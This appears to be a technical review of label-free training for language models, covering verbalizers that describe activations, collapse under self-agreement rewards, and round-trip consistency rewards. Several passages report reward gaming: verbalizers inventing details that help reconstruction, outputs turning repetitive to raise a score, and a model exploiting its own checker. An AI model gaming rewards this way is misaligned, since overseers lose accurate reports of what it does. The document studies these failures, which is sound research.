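Both explanations can be partly true, and under either one a good reconstruction gives little reason to believe a particular sentence in the description. A description can identify one activation among many without explaining it, much as a serial number identifies a bicycle. The title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) refers to this distinction.

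The experiment covers only one small and fairly old model, a small dataset and one judge. Even the ordinary NLA was far less accurate than Anthropic's for Opus 4.6, although its FVE was higher (0.70 against 0.61), so a larger model might respond differently to a bad start. In practice, the worry is subtler errors in Claude's guesses, since no sensible user would deliberately train a verbalizer on false descriptions. If Claude habitually reads suspicion or planning into certain kinds of text, the verbalizer will learn to report them, and reconstruction might not remove that habit the way it removed Carthage.

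The creators of NLAs had already warned that the descriptions contain many false claims and that the warm start introduces biases. One of them, Dan Mossing, later worked with Marco Bazzani on ways to reduce the false claims, but their paper doesn't discuss the implausible start.

### Changing what the reward measures

Several groups have tried to reduce the invented details by changing the reward. Lek and colleagues kept reconstruction but replaced the single best guess with a range of possibilities. When both vectors have length 1, the smallest average error that any reconstructor can reach for a description $z$ is

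$$2-2\,\lVert\mathbb{E}[h\mid z]\rVert$$

so the reward depends only on the average of the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation points north, south, east or west with equal probability. The description "east or west" rules out half the options, but east and west average to zero, as do all four directions together. The best possible error is 2 with or without the description, so the verbalizer gains nothing by giving it.

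Their method, Flow-NLA, adds random noise to the real activation and has the reconstructor remove it with the help of the description. If the noisy version lies between north and east, "east or west" settles the matter, and the description earns a reward. The table shows the share of claims that the source text contradicts or doesn't support:

| Model | Anthropic's released NLA | Rerun of the same method | Flow-NLA |
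| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The descriptions remained about as useful for answering questions. But most claims still had no support, because Flow-NLA mainly kept the rate of unsupported claims from rising above its level after the warm start. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their reward also favours predicting the activation over agreeing with the text.

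A more direct approach is to reward true claims. A preliminary experiment on Qwen3.6-27B first measured which words the reconstructor relied on. Replacing the names, numbers and quotations in descriptions with others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219, while rewriting the general themes lowered it by only 0.072. About 90% of those names, numbers and quotations were false, so much of the information the reconstructor used came from false details. The experimenter then added a second reward for the share of names and numbers in a description that also appear in the source text. Over 800 more steps, this share rose from 12% to 42%, and the FVE hardly changed (0.413 to 0.419).

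The result is promising because it suggests that true details can replace false ones without making reconstruction worse. However, it comes from one model and an informal write-up, and no run was reported that trained for the same 800 steps with the old reward. The check also counts only exact matches, and a verbalizer could satisfy it by naming a single high-confidence item and leaving out the rest.

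Bazzani and Mossing saw something like this when they had Claude Opus 4.8 reward true claims and penalise false ones throughout training. The NLA made fewer false claims, mainly by becoming vaguer. For example, one source text described an event for students of Korean, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago, while the NLA trained for accuracy described an academic event in a "likely university setting". When they instead added the reward only for a final 50 rounds, accuracy improved substantially with little added vagueness, though the NLA became worse at detecting concepts they had inserted into the activations. Opus 4.8 also judged the accuracy in this test, so some of the gain may reflect its particular standards.

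Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, start the loop from the other end. A frozen model reads a text of up to 64 tokens and produces an activation, and a second model tries to rebuild the text from that activation. It writes eight versions, and a third model answers questions from each one. The answers are scored against the original text, and versions also earn credit for matching its names and numbers. *Direct preference optimization* then makes the better version in a pair more likely and the worse one less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the model. Zhao and colleagues repeat this for several rounds. For one pair of models, Qwen3-4B reading activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

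| Rounds | Score on questions | Outputs that are mostly repetition | Average length in words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.389 | 1.5% | 29 |
| 1 | 0.472 | 10.8% | 41 |
| 4 | 0.624 | 36.6% | 48 |

An output is "mostly repetition" if at least half of its four-word sequences are repeats. When a larger model, Mistral-Small-24B, read its own activations, the share of such outputs reached 55.5% after four rounds. The reward counts correct answers, so repeating a phrase doesn't lower it as long as the output still contains those answers.

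Qwen3-32B supplied both the training reward and the scores in the table. A simple count of matching names and numbers is a useful check on those scores. In a separate one-round test, that measure fell from 0.232 to 0.228.

Zhao and colleagues also report that, on summaries of medical notes, their system made up a patient's name 10% of the time, compared with 87% to 99% for three methods trained to answer questions about activations. Preference training can't be the cause of this difference, because the rate was 6% before it. The system more often leaves the name out, and it gave the right one only 3% of the time. The comparison didn't include an NLA.

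All the repairs that reward truth compare descriptions with the source text. This comparison can catch invented names and quotations, but it can't confirm that a model was planning a rhyme or suspected it was being tested. Those are the claims that make NLAs valuable to auditors, and rewarding only what the text supports might teach a verbalizer to leave them out.

The implausible start suggests another way to check such claims. If several codes can reconstruct activations almost equally well, and the starting point decides which one the pair learns, then a trustworthy claim should still appear when the pair starts from a different point. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) takes a step in this direction by scoring descriptions with a second reconstructor that didn't train alongside the verbalizer. The paper calls wording that helps only the original reconstructor a "co-adapted private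 code". The second reconstructor would need a warm start from a different source, though, because two reconstructors that both learned from Claude's guesses could share the same misreadings.

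## What happens when a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself?

A simpler way to train without labels skips the return step of the round trip and rewards the model only for how much it agrees with itself. Researchers have studied this *self-agreement reward* closely and followed many runs past the point where training starts to harm the model.

A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each and sells 5 rolls, leaving 19. Suppose a model solves this problem eight times and answers 19 five times and 24 three times. The *majority-vote reward* is 1 for every solution with the most common answer, even if that answer gets less than half the votes, and 0 for the rest. Here the solutions ending in 19 get the reward, but if five solutions had left out the step of subtracting the rolls sold, those ending in 24 would have gotten it instead. Zuo and colleagues introduced this kind of training in 2025 as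 test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL).

A *confidence reward*, which requires no vote, is high when the model gave its own tokens high probabilities or when its next-token predictions were concentrated on a few candidates.

### How the leading answer grows

The majority-vote reward takes only two values, so the closed-form optimum for a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ becomes very simple. It multiplies the probability of every solution that reaches the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and then rescales everything to add up to 1. If $p$ is the total probability of the majority answer, the new value is

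$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

In other words, the odds $p/(1-p)$ grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, two updates have these effects:

| Majority answer | Start | After one update | After two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Wrong | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.83 |

If the right answer starts at 0.35 in the second row, it falls to about 0.10.

He and colleagues prove that $p$ converges to 1, whether the majority answer is right or wrong. Their theorem assumes that the majority answer to a problem stays the same throughout training and that every update makes real progress towards the optimum. Solutions that reach the majority answer keep their relative probabilities, and the probability of every other solution approaches 0.

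The formula uses the current policy as the reference model for each update. If the reference stayed at the original model, training would stop at the values 0.80 and 0.64 in the table. The choice of reference makes little difference at realistic settings, because at the tested value of $\beta=0.005$, a single step to the optimum multiplies the odds by $e^{200}$.

They checked the theorem by training on four problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per vote. The majority answers started with 7% to 15% of the samples and had at least 98.5% after 50 steps. The assumption of a stable majority is more likely to hold with 1,024 samples than with the eight they normally used. With eight, an answer with a probability of 0.60 and a single rival loses the vote about 29% of the time.

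The theorem also implies that if the initial majority is right on 600 of 1,000 problems and a typical sample is right 45% of the time, sample accuracy on those problems should rise to 60% and stay there. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) reports a similar result on 128 mathematics problems, chosen so that the model's most common answer was right on half of them. Majority-vote training raised the accuracy of single samples from 35.4% to 48.1%, just short of the 50% that sharpening alone would give.

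### Early gains, then collapse

In larger runs, accuracy doesn't stay at that level. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without instruction training, on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three contests. At first, majority-vote training matched or beat training with the correct answers. Then accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising.

They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of samples per problem, and nearly every setting eventually failed. A KL penalty of weight 0.005 delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps, as we would expect if the penalty is too weak to matter. Runs with more samples per problem collapsed sooner, even though larger votes should be more reliable. Those with 32 samples collapsed within 180 steps and those with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted a full pass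 through the data. When they combined the most stable settings, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes.

Confidence rewards fail in other ways:

| Reward | How it fails |
| --- | --- |
| Majority vote | Accuracy declines slowly |
| Self-certainty (distance of the next-token predictions from a uniform distribution) | Accuracy declines slowly |
| Probability of the whole output | Outputs become too short |
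| Average log-probability of the tokens | Outputs become repetitive |
| Low average entropy of the next-token predictions | Outputs become repetitive |

The probability of an output is the product of its token probabilities, which heavily penalizes long outputs. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.80 each score 0.107, while fifty tokens at 0.95 each score only 0.077. Averaging over tokens removes this bias but favors repetition. Once a model has repeated a sentence a few times, it can predict the next repetition almost perfectly, so each repetition raises the average.

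How soon a run collapses depends heavily on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40. Qwen2.5-1.5B lasted until about step 200, while a model of the same size that had been fine-tuned on worked solutions remained stable throughout. Larger models didn't necessarily last longer, since Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed sooner than the 1.7B version. He et al. use the time to collapse as a diagnostic. They train a model on its own votes and count the steps until fewer than 1% of its samples receive the reward that the correct answer would have given them. Across seven models, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from ordinary training on labels, and the diagnostic used 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training.

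The 1% threshold also shows that the theorem can't be the whole explanation. When the majority is right, every sample gets the correct reward, so if fewer than 1% of rewards are correct, the majority must be wrong on almost every problem, including those where it was right at the start. Majority answers must therefore have changed during training, but the theorem assumes they don't. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) observed this change directly in *When Self-Belief Misleads*. The accuracy of the majority answers declined steadily before the model's test scores dropped.

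### One problem or many?

Experiments on single problems match the theorem much more closely. He et al. trained the 1.7B model separately on each of 25 problems, with average log-probability as the reward, then checked the answer it gives when it always picks the most probable next token. Training changed this answer from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident, but whether its answer was correct didn't change.

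But training on one problem can affect others. He and colleagues also trained the model on six problems where the most confident sample was usually wrong, again one at a time. The model became more confident in those wrong answers, yet it began to solve two test problems that it hadn't trained on. These two had been picked from the earlier experiment, where both had gone from wrong to right, so sharpening was already known to help them.

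In experiments by He and colleagues, all runs lasted 600 steps, but those with 32 or 128 training problems remained stable while those with 512 or more collapsed. They also trained a model on 32 problems for which nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong. The model settled on wrong answers to all of them, but its scores on two contests still improved. Such gains must come from something other than the answers, perhaps better formatting or more regular reasoning.

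He et al. attribute the safety of small sets to local overfitting, in which the model memorises a few answers without changing its general behaviour. Another, simpler explanation may be that GRPO gets no signal from a problem once all eight samples agree on an answer. Training runs for 600 steps of 32 problems each. With a set of only 32 problems, the model sees each one 600 times, so it can reach agreement on all of them and effectively stop training. With 16,384 problems, it sees each one about once.

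In one of their experiments, training on a small set also raised accuracy above the theorem's limit. They trained two mathematics models on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 contest, without the answers. If every problem had kept its initial majority answer, accuracy could not have exceeded that of the original model's majority vote. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's vote over 1,024 samples was right 37.3% of the time before training, while its single samples were right 48.9% of the time afterward. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 50.8% and 68.1%, a difference of about five problems. The majority must have switched from wrong to right on several problems, probably because of what the model learned on the others. Hwang and Hwang saw no such gain, but they had first trained their model on the answer format, so it had less to gain from formatting.

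Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, argues that this influence between problems also causes the collapse. In Ding's model, each of $N$ problems has two possible answers, call them yes and no. The log-odds of yes on problem $i$ are

$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v$$

where $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone, $v$ is a leaning towards yes that all problems share, and $\lambda$ is the strength of that sharing. In a language model, $v$ could be a preference for short answers or for a particular number. With three samples per vote, training pushes $z_i$ on average by an amount proportional to

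$$F=p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

where $p$ is the current probability of yes.

Suppose half the problems have $p=0.62$ and half have $p=0.38$. Their pushes on $v$ are 0.057 and −0.057, which cancel. If a random fluctuation shifts $v$ slightly and the probabilities become 0.64 and 0.40, the pushes become 0.065 and −0.048. Their sum is a push towards yes, so the shared leaning grows. It keeps growing while the probabilities stay between about 0.21 and 0.79. Outside that range, a shared shift weakens instead.

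Training is therefore a race between two processes. Each problem becomes more decided only when training visits it, which happens less often in a larger dataset. But every problem contributes to the shared leaning, so that grows at the same speed however many problems there are. A larger dataset keeps problems undecided for longer and gives the shared leaning more time to take over. Collapse begins at roughly

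$$N_c\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,G}$$

problems, where $\delta$ is the size of the initial fluctuation and $G$ is larger when the model starts out less certain. In simulations with $\lambda=0.1$ and starting probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38, the threshold was about 540 problems. Above it, the reward rose to nearly 1 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, because every problem ended with the same answer. The threshold resembles the one He and colleagues found, but Ding chose $\lambda$ freely, so the resemblance is not evidence for the theory.

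Ding also trained a small neural network to decide whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. An ordinary network often collapsed to giving the same answer for every input, and this happened more often when there were more training problems. A version designed so that its answers could not be affected by a bias shared across all inputs never collapsed. When Ding added back an adjustable bias of this kind, the collapse returned.

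The theory was much worse at predicting which networks would collapse. Its best predictions based on the initial network were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One network that was safe according to the theory collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. A bonus for balanced answers stopped the network from answering yes to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network converged on another rule unrelated to the task.

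Ding didn't test a pretrained language model. The nearest evidence comes from Hwang and Hwang, who trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer 64 ten-option questions with a single letter. The model mostly settled on the same letter for different questions, as expected from a shared leaning. According to Ding, Shafayat and colleagues had already reported an extreme case in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), where a model gave the same answer to every problem.

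### Where the explanations disagree

He and colleagues blame the collapse on a mismatch between confidence and correctness, and Wang and colleagues blame it on wrong majority answers. Wang and colleagues compared ordinary majority-vote training with a run in which they removed every problem whose majority answer was wrong, and the second run was stable. They conclude that wrong majorities are the main cause, but the experiment doesn't rule out Ding's explanation. If a shared leaning turns a right majority into a wrong one, removing that problem also prevents training on it from strengthening the leaning.

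A clearer conflict is over vote size. In Ding's model, larger votes narrow the range in which problems count as undecided, so a model can train on somewhat more problems before it collapses. In the runs by He and colleagues, larger votes led to faster collapse. Both could be true if larger votes speed up training as a whole, since Ding's threshold concerns whether a run collapses, not how soon. But Ding's theory alone might be a poor guide to choosing a vote size.

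The papers also use "collapse" to mean different things. Hwang and Hwang count a problem as collapsed when one answer takes at least 95% of the samples, even if that answer is right. By that definition, collapse accompanied the rise from 35.4% to 48.1% in their run. Ding uses the word when different problems get the same answer, and He and colleagues use it when almost all the rewards are wrong.

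### Adding exploration or a few labels

The kind of collapse that Hwang and Hwang study can still make a correct minority answer disappear from the samples. Their remedy is exploration, which they define as any term that keeps probability spread over many answers. For a single problem, they find three regimes. If exploration is weak, only policies with one dominant answer are stable, and if it is strong, only spread-out policies are. In between, the outcome depends on where the policy starts. With ten possible answers, a reward equal to the chance that another sample agrees, and an exploration term that pulls the policy towards the uniform distribution, the boundaries are at exploration weights of 0.10 and 0.28.

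We can calculate by hand how large a bonus for rare answers must be to outweigh the reward for agreement. Suppose seven of eight solutions to the baker's problem give 24 and one gives 19. Each solution gets a bonus of $c$ times the negative logarithm of its answer's share of the samples. The solutions that give 24 then receive $1+c\ln(8/7)$, and the one that gives 19 receives $c\ln 8$. The rare answer scores higher only if $c\ln 7>1$, which requires $c$ to be above about 0.51.

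This holds only if the bonus is part of the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. When most samples agree, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it inflates the majority-vote part of the reward. A bonus added afterwards isn't inflated, so it has to be two to three times as large. Hwang and Hwang tested both placements on the 128 mathematics problems with $c=0.6$. At most 2% of the eligible problems ended up with one dominant answer when the bonus was added before the division, compared with 62% to 77% when it was added afterwards, which is about the same as without any bonus.

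The bonus preserved right answers but made single samples less accurate:

| Model | Single sample is right | At least one of 32 is right | Sample chosen by a separate model is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 35.4% | – | 60.3% |
| Majority vote | 48.1% | 56.1% | 52.6% |
| Majority vote with bonus | 36.5% | 71.0% | 56.9% |

With a separate model to choose among 32 samples, no training at all worked best.

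Hwang and Hwang also prove that exploration of this kind can't correct a wrong majority on its own. If a reward treats all answers alike, an answer that starts ahead stays ahead. The proof covers one problem in isolation, so it doesn't rule out a correction from training on other problems.

Labels can correct a wrong majority, but how much they help depends on which problems receive them. Wang and colleagues measure a label's value by how much it would change the advantages in GRPO. Suppose five of eight samples agree on a wrong answer. If the other three are right, the label reverses every advantage, a change of size 5.7. If the other three are also wrong, the label only sets the misleading advantages to zero, a change of size 2.8.

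Since nobody can calculate this value before buying the label, Wang and colleagues train a small classifier to predict it from the samples. Their method, CARE, keeps the majority answers that look reliable, requests labels where they seem most valuable and discards the other problems. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests, with labels for 20% of the problems in the two middle columns:

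| Model | Majority vote | Random labels | CARE | All labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23.2 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 32.0 | 32.2 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.5 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |

Labelling a random fifth of the problems brought no improvement. Those runs kept the majority votes on the other 80%, right or wrong, so much of CARE's advantage probably comes from discarding bad majority answers. Even a version that chose labels using their true value scored below CARE when it kept all the remaining votes.

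Other remedies use no labels. Shafayat and colleagues proposed computing the majority answers once, before training, or training only on problems where the model already mostly agrees with itself. Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) tested both in *RESTRAIN*, using Qwen3-4B-Base. Each averaged about 43 on six tests, compared with 42.2 for ordinary majority voting and 51.4 for training with correct answers. Their own method averaged 51.0. It gives partial credit to less common answers, penalises all samples when agreement is very low, and gives less weight to problems on which the original model disagreed with itself. On the four mathematics tests alone, it scored about three points below training with correct answers.

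### Is a round trip an internal or an external reward?

He et al. think self-agreement can't take a model far beyond what it already knows, and they see more promise in *external* rewards, which come from something other than the model's own confidence. They count DuPO's reconstruction reward as external because it compares the model's reconstruction with the original text. On this view, more text provides more training signal, even after the model has used up its initial knowledge.

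But a model judges the return leg, and if its two directions agree perfectly, the return trip adds no new evidence. On this second reading, the grading is internal, and the reward should have much the same limits as self-agreement. The two readings predict different things:

| Situation | If the reward is external | If the reward is internal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More unlabelled inputs | Accuracy keeps improving | Gains level off, and drift may set in |
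| A mistake that both directions share | Training corrects it | Training keeps or strengthens it |
| Long training | Reward and accuracy rise together | The reward rises after accuracy has stopped |
| A weak starting model | It still learns | It learns little |

Earlier results on shared mistakes and weak models favour the internal reading. Round-trip training rewarded the Lean theorem that amounted to $1>0$, and Qwen3-8B, which started with almost no knowledge of chemistry, learned almost none. The round trip alone also taught Liu and colleagues' model to translate literally. Literal translation scores highly on nearly every sentence, so it may be the kind of shared habit that grows in Ding's model.

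Unlike self-agreement, a round trip compares the result with an external input, so it penalizes outputs that lose information. A model can get a perfect majority-vote reward by giving the same answer to every problem, but it gets a poor round-trip reward if it extracts the same triples from every sentence, because it can't rebuild different sentences from identical triples. But a round trip doesn't penalize outputs that preserve the information in a wrong form.

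A frozen inverse map also keeps its standard fixed, while a majority vote changes with the policy. A fixed standard helps, but it isn't enough by itself. In one test, He and colleagues collected votes on 1,024 problems once, then used those fixed votes for 1,024 updates. The vote reward reached its maximum while accuracy on all three contests fell to zero. They used very small batches, which also caused rapid collapse with fresh votes, so we can't tell how training on fixed votes would have gone with larger batches.

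The closest test of rewarding a model by its own judgment comes from experiments on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote an expression, then checked whether it used the given numbers and reached the target. Its accuracy rose well above that of a model trained on its own confidence. The accuracy of the rewards dropped around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own checking, but then recovered and stayed above 50%. An instruction-trained 1.7B model improved from just over 60% to more than 80% with either of two checking prompts, while the base version learned with only one of them.

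He et al. also class this as an external reward, although the model does the checking. The reward worked because checking the arithmetic is much easier than finding the expression. The return leg may likewise be easier than the forward leg when it writes sentences from triples, but it isn't when it describes molecules.

Researchers could test this directly by repeating the dataset-size experiment with a round-trip reward. They would train the same model on 32, 512 and 16,000 inputs for the same number of steps, using hidden labels only to measure correctness. If the reward behaves like an external one, the largest set should produce the best model. If it behaves like one based on voting, accuracy on the largest set should peak and then fall, even as the round trip recovers more of the inputs.

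## Does round-trip training bring out knowledge the model already had?

Kong and colleagues conclude that enforcing round-trip consistency unlocks a model's *latent knowledge*, meaning knowledge that we can show the model has but that it doesn't use when asked in the ordinary way. Better scores alone don't establish this, because training may instead have taught the model something new or merely improved its formatting. But we can test predictions that follow from the claim.

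| If training brings out latent knowledge | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- |
| The right output was already among the original model's samples | Training solves inputs that many samples from the original model never solved |
| Knowledge the model has in one direction becomes usable in the other | A weak direction stays weak even though its inverse is strong |
| Untrained tasks that need the same knowledge improve | They don't improve, or they improve just as much after training on a meaningless reward |
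| The model gains little where it lacks the knowledge | A model that knows nothing about the subject gains as much as one that does |

### Was the right answer among the samples?

The usual way to check is *best-of-k*, the share of inputs for which at least one of $k$ samples is right. Suppose two models both improve from 30% to 50% on single samples:

| | One sample is right | At least one of 32 is right |
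| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 30% → 50% | 50% → 50% |
| Model B | 30% → 50% | 30% → 50% |

Before training, Model A could solve half the inputs, but only on some attempts. Training made it solve them reliably. Model B now solves inputs it never solved before.

Kong and colleagues don't report best-of-k, so we can't tell which model theirs resembles. They say the trained model still proposes varied ingredients for a product, but they don't measure the variety for individual products.

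The closest evidence comes from the mathematics experiment in which She and colleagues used the round trip only to choose among existing solutions. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 20.0% to 38.7%, so its samples must have contained a right solution for at least 38.7% of the problems. That 18.7-point increase is much larger than the 6.3 points the same model gained from training, although the two were measured on different sets of contests. Training on the hidden-number reward may therefore have added nothing that wasn't already in the samples. Training can also remove right answers from the samples, as majority-vote training did in Hwang and Hwang's experiment.

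Another comparison by Kong and colleagues helps separate the effect of the round trip from simple sharpening. They trained ChemDFM to describe molecules with a reward for confident next-token predictions and no return trip. BLEU rose from 0.286 to 0.390, compared with 0.447 for the round-trip reward, so rewarding confidence alone produced about two thirds of the gain. Kong and colleagues suspect that the rest came from hidden knowledge that the model used to check itself. It could also have come from longer and more specific descriptions, which the round trip favors, since BLEU penalizes short ones.

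### Knowledge that works in only one direction

A model may have a correct answer that never appears in its samples if it learned the fact in the other direction. Berglund and colleagues tested this with a made-up director, Daphne Barrington, and a made-up film, *A Journey Through Time*. A model trained on "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" can complete the sentence when given her name, but usually can't name her when asked who directed the film. They called this the *reversal curse*, in which a model taught that A is B may fail on "B is A". Ordinary training on the sentence teaches the model to predict the title from the name that precedes it, but not the name from the title.

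A round trip could in principle overcome the reversal curse. Given the film's title, the policy would name a director, and the frozen inverse would score how probable the title is given that name. The inverse can predict the title from the director's name, so it would give "Daphne Barrington" a high reward. But the policy has to produce her name first. With 12 samples per title, a name with a probability of one in 100 turns up in about 11% of groups, but one with a probability of one in a million turns up in only about one group in 83,000, so training would hardly ever reward it.

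Back-translation avoids this problem, because the model would complete the sentence for each name on a list and then train to predict the name from the film. Kong and colleagues tried the equivalent in chemistry by having ChemDFM generate molecules from real descriptions and then learn to write those descriptions from the molecules. Even with real descriptions to imitate, it reached a BLEU score of only 0.379, so the reward worked better here.

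ChemDFM is also a natural test case, because it predicts a reaction's products far more accurately than its ingredients. If round-trip training moved knowledge from the strong direction to the weak one, ChemDFM should have become much better at proposing ingredients, but its exact-match score on that task fell by two points. The results for describing molecules fit the prediction much better. ChemDFM was already fairly good at the return step, generating molecules from descriptions, and its descriptions improved more than anything else.

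Even when a model learns both directions, it may store them separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined models that had overcome the reversal curse through *masking*, which hides words and trains the model to restore them. They used two kinds of model. One can read the text on both sides of a gap. The other is an ordinary language model that first sees the sentence with words missing and then has to write it out in full. The table shows how often each answered reversed questions about facts that its training text stated in only one direction:

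| Facts | Ordinary training | Masking, two-sided model | Masking, ordinary model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arbitrary symbols | near 0% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% |
| Fictional celebrities | near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% |

The last two columns aren't a fair comparison because the models differ in size and design. More importantly, when Coda-Forno and colleagues never hid the first item of a fact, such as Barrington's name, accuracy on reversed questions fell to 0% in all three rows. The models had to be trained to predict the name from the title, and training in the other direction didn't substitute for that.

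Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' activations just before the answer to a forward question and just before the answer to its reverse, and found that they were far apart. They also trained a simple classifier to recognise the step from a fact to its own reverse. For the ordinary model, the classifier couldn't tell this step from a step to an unrelated fact. For the two-sided model, it mostly confused the reverse with other facts about the same subject. They conclude that the models probably hold two separate entries instead of one shared fact.

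This evidence is suggestive at best. The distances are averages over 20 facts, and the classifier could detect only linear patterns. The activations also come from just before the model writes "Barrington" in one case and the film's title in the other, so we would expect them to differ even if both drew on a shared fact earlier in the network. And a model can't derive a film's director from general rules, whereas chemical reactions follow rules that it could use in both directions.

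Still, the results weaken Kong and colleagues' argument for round-trip training, that a consistent model must have learned the fundamental rules behind the data. The models in the first row answered nearly every reversed question with no sign of a shared representation. Separate entries for the two directions are useful for a reward, though, because they make it easier for the directions to disagree.

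### Do untrained tasks improve?

Kong and colleagues trained LlaSMol on reaction prediction and retrosynthesis, then tested it on predicting properties of molecules, which the reward had never covered.

| Property | Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solubility in water (ESOL) | Error | 1.438 | 1.359 |
| Preference for fat over water (Lipo) | Error | 1.09 | 1.01 |
| Crossing from the blood into the brain (BBBP) | Score | 74.1 | 74.6 |
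| Toxicity in clinical trials (Clintox) | Score | 91.8 | 93.1 |

All four results improved, as we would expect if training brought out general chemical knowledge, but the changes are small. ESOL measures solubility on a logarithmic scale, so a typical prediction was off by a factor of about 27 before training and 23 afterwards. BBBP contains about 2,000 molecules. If the test used a tenth of them and the score is plain accuracy, the half-point gain means the model classified one more molecule correctly.

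Kong and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. If training had no effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all four would still improve about 6% of the time. They also don't report a comparison run with a meaningless reward, which would test whether further practice at writing answers in the expected form could produce the same gain.

In a separate experiment, Kong and colleagues applied the round trip to property prediction. After training on labels, the model predicted whether a molecule has a property, and the inverse direction scored how probable the molecule was given that answer. There are only two possible answers, so the right one is easy to find by sampling. The reward favours whichever answer makes the molecule more probable, which draws on what the model has learned about generating molecules with the property. The BBBP score rose from 74.1% to 75.7%.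 On SIDER, a collection of drug side effects, it rose from 68.9% after the labelled training to 71.3%. The experiment shows how one direction could inform the other, but again there are no error bars.

Round-trip training did little where knowledge was missing, and Qwen3-8B still got none of the retrosynthesis problems right. This is consistent with the claim about latent knowledge but hardly supports it, because a reward based on correct answers would also have nothing to reinforce if every sample were wrong. A better test would be to teach a model half of a set of invented facts in one direction, then run round-trip training on all of them. Any gains on the half it had never seen could not come from latent knowledge.

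### Finding knowledge through consistency

The hope that consistency can reveal what a model knows is older than round-trip rewards for language models. In 2022, Burns and colleagues introduced *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which looks for truth in a model's activations without labels. It takes a statement, adds "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another, and records the activations for both. A *probe*, a simple function of the activations, turns each into a probability of being true. If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the two probabilities, training makes this loss as small as possible:

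$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, since "Yes" and "No" can't both be right. The second keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to both answers every time. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 also give 0.01, so the loss doesn't distinguish truth from falsehood. It has the same symmetry as the extractor that swaps left and right knees. Researchers typically choose the direction that gives better results.

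CCS was more accurate than simply asking the model across ten datasets. But in 2023, Farquhar and colleagues objected that many features other than truth satisfy the same constraints. Suppose a prompt mentions that Alice thinks a film review is positive, then asks whether it is. Alice would agree with exactly one of the answers "Yes" and "No", so a probe that detects her opinion gets the lowest possible loss. Farquhar's team showed that CCS sometimes picks up a character's opinion instead of the right answer.

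*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces *Internal Coherence Maximization* (ICM), which adds a much stronger requirement. ICM labels a whole set of examples so that the model can predict each label from all the others. In the baker's problem, if the other labels mark correct arithmetic as true, the model will predict "true" for 19 rolls and "false" for 24. Labelling all even answers as true would also follow a rule, but the model is less likely to infer that rule from the examples.

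For a labelled set $D$, the score is

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled examples})-I(D)$$

where $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both labelled true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step, it picks an example, gives it the label the model considers most probable, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps every change that raises the score and occasionally one that lowers it, which helps it escape from poor early choices. The model can then train on the finished labels.

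| Task | CCS | ICM | Human-made labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 67.0% | 77.0 ± 0.8% | 78.1 ± 0.5% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9 ± 0.6% | 92.0 ± 1.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0 ± 0.7% | 65.5 ± 0.6% |
| Identifying an author's gender from a blog post | – | 79.7 ± 0.4% | 80.5 ± 0.3% |

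The labels in the last column are the datasets' reference answers, except in the third row, where each label is one crowd worker's judgment. In the blog task, human annotators were right only 60% of the time.

This is much better evidence of latent knowledge than the chemistry results. The Llama models in the first three tasks scored between 48% and 60% when asked directly, close to guessing. ICM came within about a point of training on reference answers, and Wen and colleagues report the spread across three runs. ICM's labels also worked better than randomly corrupted labels of equal accuracy, which suggests that even its mistakes are consistent with how the model already represents the task.

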